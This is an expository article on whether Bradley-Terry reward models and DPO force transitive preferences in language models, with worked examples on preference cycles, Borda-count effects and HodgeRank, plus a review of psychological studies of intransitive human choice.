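# Scalar reward models and whether they make a language model's preferences transitive

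## How human comparisons are turned into a trained model

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number, a score for how good people would find that answer. AI companies use reward models to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns scores that agree with their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

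Scores are numbers, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. This property is called transitivity, and theories of rational choice usually require it of a rational person's preferences. Actual people sometimes choose in a circle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. When a language model is trained using scores based on people's choices, what happens to these circles and whether the model's own preferences are transitive both depend on the details of the training.

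In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the modern method of training on human comparisons to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of their play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the recipe of fine-tuning a model on example answers, training a reward model on comparisons, and then optimizing the fine-tuned model against the reward model. ChatGPT later made this recipe famous.

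### From one choice to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical comparison. The prompt (the text a user sends to the model) asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. An annotator, someone hired to judge such pairs, picks the polite one. The prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$ are then added to the dataset as one entry.

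Some interfaces collect more than a winner and a loser. Annotators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale to mark how much better one response was than the other. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs (six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine). But Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of the book's companion course that almost everyone trains on only a winner and a loser. The collection method affects whether cycles can appear in the data. Pairs taken from one person's ranking can't form a cycle, even if that person would have produced one by judging each pair separately. A cycle also can't appear where the dataset has only one pair per prompt.

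To turn choices into scores, developers assume a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two points 88%. Only the gap counts: adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Zeng and colleagues also give the psychological story behind the formula, in which an annotator perceives each response's true score plus some random error and picks whichever total is higher. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the Bradley-Terry formula comes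 out exactly.

Nobody knows the true scores, so a network has to estimate them. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a single pair this means lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores one point higher than the loser, 0.69 if the scores are tied, and 1.31 if the winner scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

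The network scores each response separately, and training compares the two only by subtracting one score from the other. Everything that influenced the annotator (accuracy, tone, length, taste, the layout of the interface) has to be represented by one number per response.

### From a score to a policy

The next step uses the scores to change the language model. It helps to think of the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over all the responses it might give to a prompt. The policy before preference training is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

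$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the responses from the policy $\pi$. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on text much like the reference policy's own, and its scores become unreliable on very different text.

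This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the quantity above equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The $Z(x)$ term does not depend on the policy, so the best one can do is bring the divergence to zero by setting $\pi=\pi^*$. In words: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale.

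Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses.

| Response | Score | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 2 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 20.9% | 71.5% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| C | 0 | 70% | 53.8% | 9.2% |

With the heavy penalty, the optimal policy still gives the worst response more than half the time, because the reference policy gave it such a high probability. So the order of the probabilities need not match the order of the scores. The scores' order is reflected in how much each probability has changed from the reference policy. At β = 2, A's probability has roughly doubled, B's has grown by about a quarter and C's has shrunk.

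A language model has too many possible responses to list, so nobody can compute $Z(x)$. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore approach the optimum by sampling responses, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The formula describes the optimum, but a trained model may not reach it.

### DPO and the implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the formula also works backwards. If the scores determine the optimal policy, the optimal policy must reveal the scores. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

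$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and the ratio compares the probabilities that the two policies give to response $y$ on prompt $x$. In the table, at β = 2, the implicit rewards of A, B and C come to 1.47, 0.47 and −0.53. These are the original scores of 2, 1 and 0, all shifted down by 0.53.

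Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this quantity into the reward-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each step raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, and the update is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, DPO often lowers both probabilities, the loser's by more, a side effect Lambert discusses.

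DPO still gives each response a single score that does not depend on the response it is compared with. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different formula for the score. Rafailov and colleagues state that their procedure amounts to fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any Bradley-Terry reward function can take this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) separate two approximations in ordinary RLHF. The first is converting pairwise preferences into scores for single responses, and the second is relying on a reward model to score responses unlike those in its training data. They note that DPO removes the reliance on a reward model but keeps the conversion. Several later variants of DPO also keep it. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one and SimPO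 drops the reference policy, but both still subtract one response's score from the other's.

### What developers still use in 2026

Lambert writes that most preference tuning still relies on Bradley-Terry models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists Bradley-Terry as the most common reward-model objective. DPO became popular in late 2023, once people discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert says leading models still use it and its relatives extensively because they are simple, even though several comparisons have found reinforcement learning slightly better. The source of the preference data has changed more than the training methods, and most popular datasets for DPO-style training now come from a language model acting as judge. A human judgment costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

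Preference training is now only one part of what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. For reasoning, *PaperGym* (2026) describes the dominant approach as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right and nobody compares two responses. In another newer method, a judge model marks each response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Both methods still give each response a single number. In *APTER* (2026), for instance, the rubric-based reinforcement learning combines the marks on all the criteria into one scalar reward per response.

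Some recent training methods depart from the formulas above. Many developers drop the KL penalty when they train reasoning models, so the closed-form solution, with its reference policy, no longer describes the policy they are training toward. Several 2026 recipes finish by training the final model to imitate a set of specialist models token by token (nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, by Lambert's count). The companies behind the leading closed models have not published their full recipes. Anyone who tests the choices of a current commercial model is testing the product of all these stages, so they can't attribute the result to the Bradley-Terry part alone.

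### Transitivity and cycles

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she instead prefers C to A, she has a preference cycle. Zeng and colleagues state that when preferences are transitive and complete (she can compare every pair of options), a reward function can represent them by always giving the preferred option a higher score. No reward function can represent a cycle this way, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

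Cycles can also appear in a group whose members are each consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is known as a Condorcet cycle. This matters for RLHF because developers pool the judgments of many annotators.

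Pooled judgments give the rate at which one option beats another, so transitivity has to be defined for probabilities. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Weak | Strong |
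|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 80% | holds | holds |
| 60% | 70% | 55% | holds | fails |
| 60% | 70% | 30% | fails | fails |

The bottom row shows a cycle because C beats A 70% of the time. The middle row has a clear order of A, B, C, but A's advantage over C is oddly small.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong condition automatically, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it can't be smaller than either. The model is also stricter than that condition. Given rates of 60% and 70%, it allows only one value for the remaining pair, about 78%, so even the top row of the table does not quite fit.

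Individual judgments are noisy, so they can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences are transitive. Under a Bradley-Terry model with three equally good responses, each comparison is a coin flip, and the three results form a cycle one time in four. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this still happens about 13% of the time. A cycle in the raw labels is therefore weak evidence of a cyclic preference. Stronger evidence would be preference rates, measured over many judgments, that violate weak stochastic transitivity.

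### The claim and its two parts

From all this it is tempting to draw a conclusion about the models themselves, which has two parts:

1. A single score discards any preference cycles in the human feedback.
2. The trained model therefore ends up with transitive preferences of its own.

The claims joined by "therefore" need different evidence. Algebra can settle most of the claim about discarded cycles, because it concerns the score that a reward model (or DPO's implicit reward) assigns to responses to one prompt. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models and several alternatives assume transitivity and so cannot explicitly represent cyclic feedback. How much this matters in practice depends on how often human preferences form cycles, which is a question about people. It also depends on whether developers use a single score at all, since Nash learning trains without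 one.

Whether a language model's own preferences are transitive is a question about its behaviour. To find out whether the model prefers A to B, a researcher writes a prompt that describes both and asks it to pick one. Separate prompts compare B with C and C with A. The three answers are the model's elicited choices, which may or may not be transitive, and a researcher can only find out by asking. To tell whether training made them transitive, the researcher has to ask the model both before and after training.

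## What a single score does with a preference cycle

To represent the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, a reward model would need all three of the gaps $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$ to be positive. But

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

whatever the scores are, and three positive numbers can't add up to zero. The same argument rules out cycles of any length. It applies equally to DPO's implicit reward.

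When the comparisons contain a cycle, training still minimizes the average loss and produces a set of scores. The effect on the language model depends on those scores.

### Getting the order right and getting the percentages right

We might ask only that the scores order responses correctly, so that one response scores higher than another exactly when most annotators prefer it. Leaving ties aside, such scores exist whenever the majority preferences contain no cycle. We can build them by finding a response that no other response beats, scoring it above all the others, and repeating with the rest. There is always an unbeaten response, because otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and with finitely many responses we would eventually return to an earlier one, forming a cycle.

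The Bradley-Terry model has to get the percentages right as well. This is easiest to see in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 for a 50% preference, 0.41 for 60% and 2.20 for 90%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B equal the gap $r_A-r_B$. The gaps around a triangle add up to zero, so the log-odds must too:

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}+\log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}}=0.$$

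Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the condition is also sufficient. If it holds for every triangle, some set of scores reproduces all the percentages exactly. They were studying Elo, the chess rating system, which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale.

Transitive preferences can fail this test. The earlier rates of 60%, 70% and 80% narrowly fail, with a sum of −0.13, and replacing 80% with 55% raises the sum to 1.05. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that this is generally true of real-world games, which are transitive even though no set of ratings has gaps that explain all the results.

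Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that wrong percentages don't matter much because a reward model only has to identify the better response, which any correctly ordered scores will do. This is fair if developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses. Under training with a KL penalty, the size of the gap between two scores also matters because it determines how far the language model's probabilities move. The fitted order can also be wrong, even for transitive data, as *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) points out for Elo.

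### A worked example

Suppose many annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt, and they compare each pair equally often. They prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time.

These rates add up to 210%. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the rates for a group of such people would add up to at most 200%. If the same people judged all three pairs, at least one in ten of them agreed with all three statements, which makes their preferences a cycle.

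The Bradley-Terry fit depends on how often each response wins on average.

| Response | Win rates | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% against B, 40% against C | 65% | 0.417 |
| C | 60% against A, 40% against B | 50% | 0 |
| B | 10% against A, 60% against C | 35% | −0.417 |

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so we can set C's score to 0. A's average win rate is as far above 50% as B's is below it, so their scores are $s$ and $-s$ for some $s$. At the minimum of the loss, the sum of A's predicted win rates equals the sum of its actual ones, so $\sigma(2s)+\sigma(s)=0.9+0.4$. Solving this gives $s\approx0.417$ and the following predictions.

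| Pair | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |
| C over B | 40% | 60% |

The fitted order A, C, B reverses two of the three majorities. The average loss on each reversed pair is 0.76, worse than the 0.69 from treating every comparison as a coin flip. The fit makes up for this on A and B, where the loss is 0.44.

Any order has to reverse at least one majority here. A, B, C and C, A, B each reverse only one, and they each agree with 63% of the individual judgments. The fitted order, A, C, B, reverses two majorities and agrees with 57% of the judgments.

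Balduzzi and colleagues found a real case of the same pattern among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. The Elo ratings implied the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, giving the first version a 41% chance against the second and a 58% chance against Zen.

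The next step of training turns a modest gap in scores into a strong preference. With a reference policy that gives each response a third of the probability, and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A about 98%, C 1.5% and B 0.02%. But 60% of annotators prefer C to A, so a model that always answered C would beat the trained model in about 60% of comparisons. DPO has the same optimum. With a heavier penalty, β = 1, the policy would give A 48%, C 31% and B 21%.

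In a balanced cycle, each response beats the next two-thirds of the time, so every response has an average win rate of 50%. The reward model therefore gives them all the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Training on these scores leaves the policy unchanged, even though the annotators had a clear preference in every pair.

A small change in the win rates can break this tie. If A's win rate against B rises from 67% to 70% and the other two rates stay the same, A's share at β = 0.1 goes from 33% to 49%. A cycle in the feedback can therefore have no effect on the model or a very large one, depending on how uneven its win rates are.

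### Why the fit follows average win rates

The order of the fitted scores comes straight from the loss. When we differentiate the average loss with respect to the score of a response $a$, each comparison with another response $c$ contributes the difference between the predicted and the actual win rate. At the minimum these differences add up to zero:

$$\sum_{c}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c}p_{ac}.$$

We can include $a$ itself in the sum, counted as winning half the time against itself, since this adds 0.5 to both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of the score for every response. A response with a higher score therefore has a higher total on the right, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

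This order is the result of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on each ballot. The connection to preference learning is fairly old, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves it for a situation typical of RLHF, where something missing from the reward model's input influences the labels. The paper calls this hidden context, which might be the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. A reward model averages over hidden context, and the paper's theorem shows that this average is the Borda count.

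A simulation tested whether scores learned from comparisons follow the Borda count or the average value. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at the number itself. Above 0.8, half the people valued an option at twice its number and half valued it at nothing, so the average value was still the number itself. A method that learned average values would rank larger numbers higher. But half the people ranked the options above 0.8 last, so the Borda count fell by about half just above 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

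Siththaranjan and colleagues' test on real data is less direct. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both, then tested them on pairs of one safe response and one harmful response that someone had tricked a model into writing. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. They attribute the last figure to Borda-style averaging. That explanation fits, but many other ways of averaging two conflicting sets of labels would also produce a figure between the other two.

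Because the Borda count averages, it can contradict a majority even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, and red beats green unanimously, so the majorities are transitive, with blue first. But red gets seven pairwise wins (five against green and two against blue), blue six and green two. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts red first. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would answer red about 95% of the time, although three of the five people prefer blue.

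The three people who like blue could put it first by falsely claiming to prefer green to red. Blue would then have six wins, green five and red four. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, it ranks the preferred response higher. The Borda count also tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency may be part of why some models feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training.

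### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

The Borda result assumes that every pair gets the same number of comparisons. If annotators compare some pairs more often, those pairs count for more in the loss and the order can change. In the worked example, C overtakes A once annotators compare A with C more than 2.5 times as often as the other pairs. If they compare A with C four times as often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives C 79% and A 21%, whereas A got 98% with the same preferences and equal numbers of comparisons.

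Developers rarely choose pairs evenly. They usually draw both responses from the language model itself, so the responses it writes most often appear in the most comparisons. A small change to the proof above shows that if the two responses are drawn independently from one policy, the scores rank responses by their average win rate against a response from that policy. When a policy writes C more than two-thirds of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, B gets the top score because it beats C.

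Adding near-copies of a response has the same effect. If the worked example contains five almost identical versions of C, one A and one B, and all pairs are compared equally often, B wins 52% of its comparisons on average, each C wins 50% and A wins 48%. B moves from last to first and A from first to last, although no one's preferences have changed. Voting theorists call this sensitivity to clones, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists it among the weaknesses that reward models share with the Borda count.

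The theorem also assumes that each response can have whatever score fits best. A real reward model computes scores from the text, so it can't adjust them one at a time. It usually can't learn a separate win rate for each response either, because a typical response appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues point out. It has to rely on what it has learned from similar responses. The Borda order is therefore what an ideally flexible model would learn from unlimited data.

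Less flexible models can do worse. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters and require the reward to be a polynomial function of a response's position in a fixed space. For every fixed degree, they construct a case in which all the voters prefer one response to another, but the fitted reward ranks the second higher. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with limits on their parameters. In these cases, fitting the comparisons on which voters disagree uses up the model's flexibility, so it can miss a small difference on which they all agree. Because the cases are constructed, we can't infer from them how often a large reward model makes this mistake.

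### Splitting preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, now known as HodgeRank, for measuring how much of the information in the comparisons is lost when they are reduced to scores. It splits any table of log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't.

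When every pair has data, a response's score is the average of its log-odds against every response, counting zero against itself. In the worked example, A gets (2.20 − 0.41 + 0)/3 = 0.60, B gets −0.60 and C gets 0. The differences between these scores are the transitive part of the log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
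| A over B | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. With only the cyclic part, each response would beat the next one in the cycle 73% of the time. With only the transitive part, A would beat B 77% of the time, and A would beat C and C would beat B about 65% of the time each.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole. By this measure, the cyclic part makes up 58% of the example, all of the balanced cycle, and none of any data that fits the Bradley-Terry model.

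Jiang and colleagues propose reporting the size of the leftover part with any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". Their method also handles missing pairs and weights each pair by its number of comparisons. With more options, it separates cycles among three neighbours from longer ones. In their example, gourmets might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A ranking of such data reliably places the second group above the first, but its order within each group is meaningless.

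The cyclic part of the preferences affects the scores in a Bradley-Terry fit, because the fit matches average win rates, which aren't the same as average log-odds. In the example, the fitted scores are 0.42, 0 and −0.42, but without the cyclic part they would be 0.60, 0 and −0.60. Balduzzi and colleagues come close to saying that the fit keeps the transitive part and discards the cyclic part when they describe Elo as essentially an average of log-odds and blame its failures on the cyclic component.

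The average win rate and the average log-odds can even give different orders. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, C beats A 70% and C beats B 60%. C has the higher average win rate, by 65% to 64.5%, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts C first. HodgeRank puts A first because A has a much higher average log-odds. Going from 90% to 99% adds a lot to the log-odds but little to the win rate.

That example also shows that the cyclic part can be large without a cycle. The majorities there are transitive, with C over A over B, but the cyclic part is 1.68 for each pair, larger than in the worked example. The cyclic part measures how far the data depart from the triangle condition, the stricter of the two standards.

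Most RLHF datasets have too few comparisons per prompt to calculate the split for each prompt, because a single pair of responses cannot form a cycle.

### Why training on scores can still work

A reward model can reverse majorities, reward near-copies and rank a response first when most people would prefer another. Chatbots trained with reward models became popular anyway. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how developers collect labels.

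Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, because hiring a second annotator for every pair would double the cost. Different people may judge different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. With one label per pair, they prove that the fitted scores follow a ranking if the labels are consistent with it, and that a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score.

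*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists this theorem next to the Borda result. The two are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because with one label per pair every win rate is either 0% or 100%. A response's average win rate is then its number of wins divided by its number of opponents. Among $n$ responses, one that beats all the others has $n-1$ wins, and no other response can have more than $n-2$. In the colour example, the Borda count went against the majority because red's unanimous win over green counted for more than blue's narrow wins, whereas with single labels every win counts the same.

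(Strictly speaking, the loss has no minimum when one response wins everything, since raising its score always lowers the loss a little more. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.)

The theorem is correct, but it explains less than it might seem to, because the majority that the scores respect is only one person per pair. Suppose one randomly chosen annotator judges each pair in the worked example. The labels put A on top 36% of the time, C 24% and B 6%. In the remaining 34%, they form a cycle and the three scores tie. The fitted scores depend on which labels were drawn, and those labels may poorly reflect what most annotators think.

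A reward model also doesn't learn each prompt separately. If thousands of similar prompts have responses resembling A, B and C, with one label per pair, about 90% of the labels comparing A-like and B-like responses favour the A-like one. A network that treats these cases alike again fits rates of 90%, 60% and 60%, so the Borda count applies again. The theorem's guarantee for majorities holds only to the extent that the network can tell the prompts apart.

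The assumption fits some datasets better than others. If a prompt has only two responses, the result is trivial. InstructGPT's annotators ranked the responses, and pairs from one ranking can't form a cycle, although Xiao and colleagues point to InstructGPT as a setting where cycles could arise. Cycles may well be common where annotators judge the pairs separately. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with just three annotators, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

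Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of single labels largely incidental, a by-product of saving money. For datasets with several labels per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair, then training only on the winner. The fitted scores then rank the options by their number of majority wins, as in Copeland's voting rule. In the colour example, blue has two wins, red one and green none, so blue comes first, as most people would want.

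In the worked example, each response has one majority win, so the scores tie and the policy stays at the reference. The standard method would have given A a probability of 98%. The tie avoids strongly favoring A when 60% of annotators prefer C to A, but it also ignores that 90% prefer A to B. The vote also needs several annotators for every pair, which is the expense developers were avoiding.

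## How often human preferences form cycles

A method that can't represent cycles loses little if human feedback rarely contains them. Psychologists have looked for cycles in individual choices since the 1950s, and social choice theorists have calculated how often majorities should form them. The comparisons used for training are harder to check for cycles because of how developers collect the data.

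### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cycles in individuals comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He had people choose between two gambles at a time, each shown as a wheel with a winning sector. His main experiment used five gambles. The table lists them with the prizes in 2007 dollars that a later replication used.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
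|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, which is hard to see on a wheel. A person might ignore the difference and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference between a and e is four times as large, so the same person might notice it and choose e over a, which would complete a cycle.

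Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each judged all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it in most of the trials, which made this a test of weak stochastic transitivity. He concluded that people show consistent and predictable cycles under the right conditions.

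Many researchers took Tversky's finding as settled. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted 110 studies after 1985 that cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice more generally. But Iverson and Falmagne had already reanalysed his data in 1985 and found that only one of his violations was statistically significant. The standard test assumes that the best-fitting probabilities can move freely in every direction, but here they lie on the boundary of what transitivity allows, and the correct test has to account for that.

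### Changing preferences can look cyclic

Regenwetter and colleagues also object to Tversky's criterion itself. In their example, a student offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places, three times a week. She picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in three different buildings on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her ranking is consistent each day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices across days.

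They therefore propose a different test. Suppose a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, but the ranking can change from one moment to the next. The rates for A over B, B over C and C over A can then add up to at most 200%, the limit that the earlier worked example broke. The usual way to write this limit is the triangle inequality,

$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1.$$

With up to five options, some mixture of rankings can produce any set of rates that satisfies every such inequality. The student's advisor meets this condition, since her rates add up to exactly 200%. A second advisor in the example picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings could produce them, because any mixture that matches the first two rates must rank A over C at least 80% of the time.

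Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies. Six of Tversky's eight participants had rates outside the limits, but only one significantly so. Among 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, 12 fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce at a 5% threshold. The most striking individual violations came from a study of gray jays, where four of 12 birds failed the test.

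They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students, this time without screening. The students judged his gambles, a second set of money gambles with equal average payoffs, and a set with gift certificates as prizes. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two significantly violated the triangle inequalities. The researchers attributed both violations to chance, since a 5% threshold would produce two or three false positives in 54 tests. However, both came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. If the three sets of gambles count as independent tests, the chance of any of the 18 students producing two such violations by luck is about half a percent, so that student may really have had cyclic preferences.

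The raw choices contained many more cycles than this. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's first choices on every pair, then the second choices, and so on, and counted the cycles among three gambles within each group. Each student had 200 triples per set that could be cyclic. On average, about 11% were cyclic in each of the two money sets and just under 3% in the gift-certificate set. One student had 55 cyclic triples in a set, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin flips, and still passed the test comfortably. The student who failed had only 29 in one of the two sets.

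Counting cycles can mislead even without noise, because the effect of reversing one preference depends on which pair is reversed. If the numbers 0 to 101 are ranked from largest to smallest, reversing only the preference between 0 and 2 creates one three-number cycle, while reversing only the preference between 0 and 101 creates 100 of them.

The advisor's ranking is consistent on any given day, but that doesn't help a reward model. Her three rates of two-thirds form the balanced cycle, for which the Bradley-Terry fit gives every option the same score. The building she teaches in is hidden context, like an annotator's mood or instructions. Training depends on the rates, so weak stochastic transitivity is the more relevant standard here, even if violating it doesn't make a person irrational. Iverson and Falmagne found one clear violation of it, among people whom Tversky had selected for their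 inconsistency.

### The dispute since 2011

A test based only on choice rates can also miss real cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half the days, and has the opposite preferences on the other half. Each option then beats each of the others 50% of the time, which satisfies the triangle inequalities, even though the person's preferences form a cycle every day. To detect the cycles, a researcher would have to look at each day's answers together.

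In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Birnbaum questioned Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that each choice is an independent draw from the person's mixture of rankings. If people instead keep the same preferences for a while, the pattern of their answers carries information that the choice rates leave out. Birnbaum prefers to ask every question more than once and use disagreements between the answers to estimate how often people make mistakes. Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, answered in *Reply* (2013) that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and give results that don't replicate within the same participant.

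Statisticians have also disagreed about Tversky's original data. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several explanations and sided with Tversky. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that the comparison left out mixtures of rankings. Researchers have also continued to argue over new data, and later contributions include Pogrebna and Butler's *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018).

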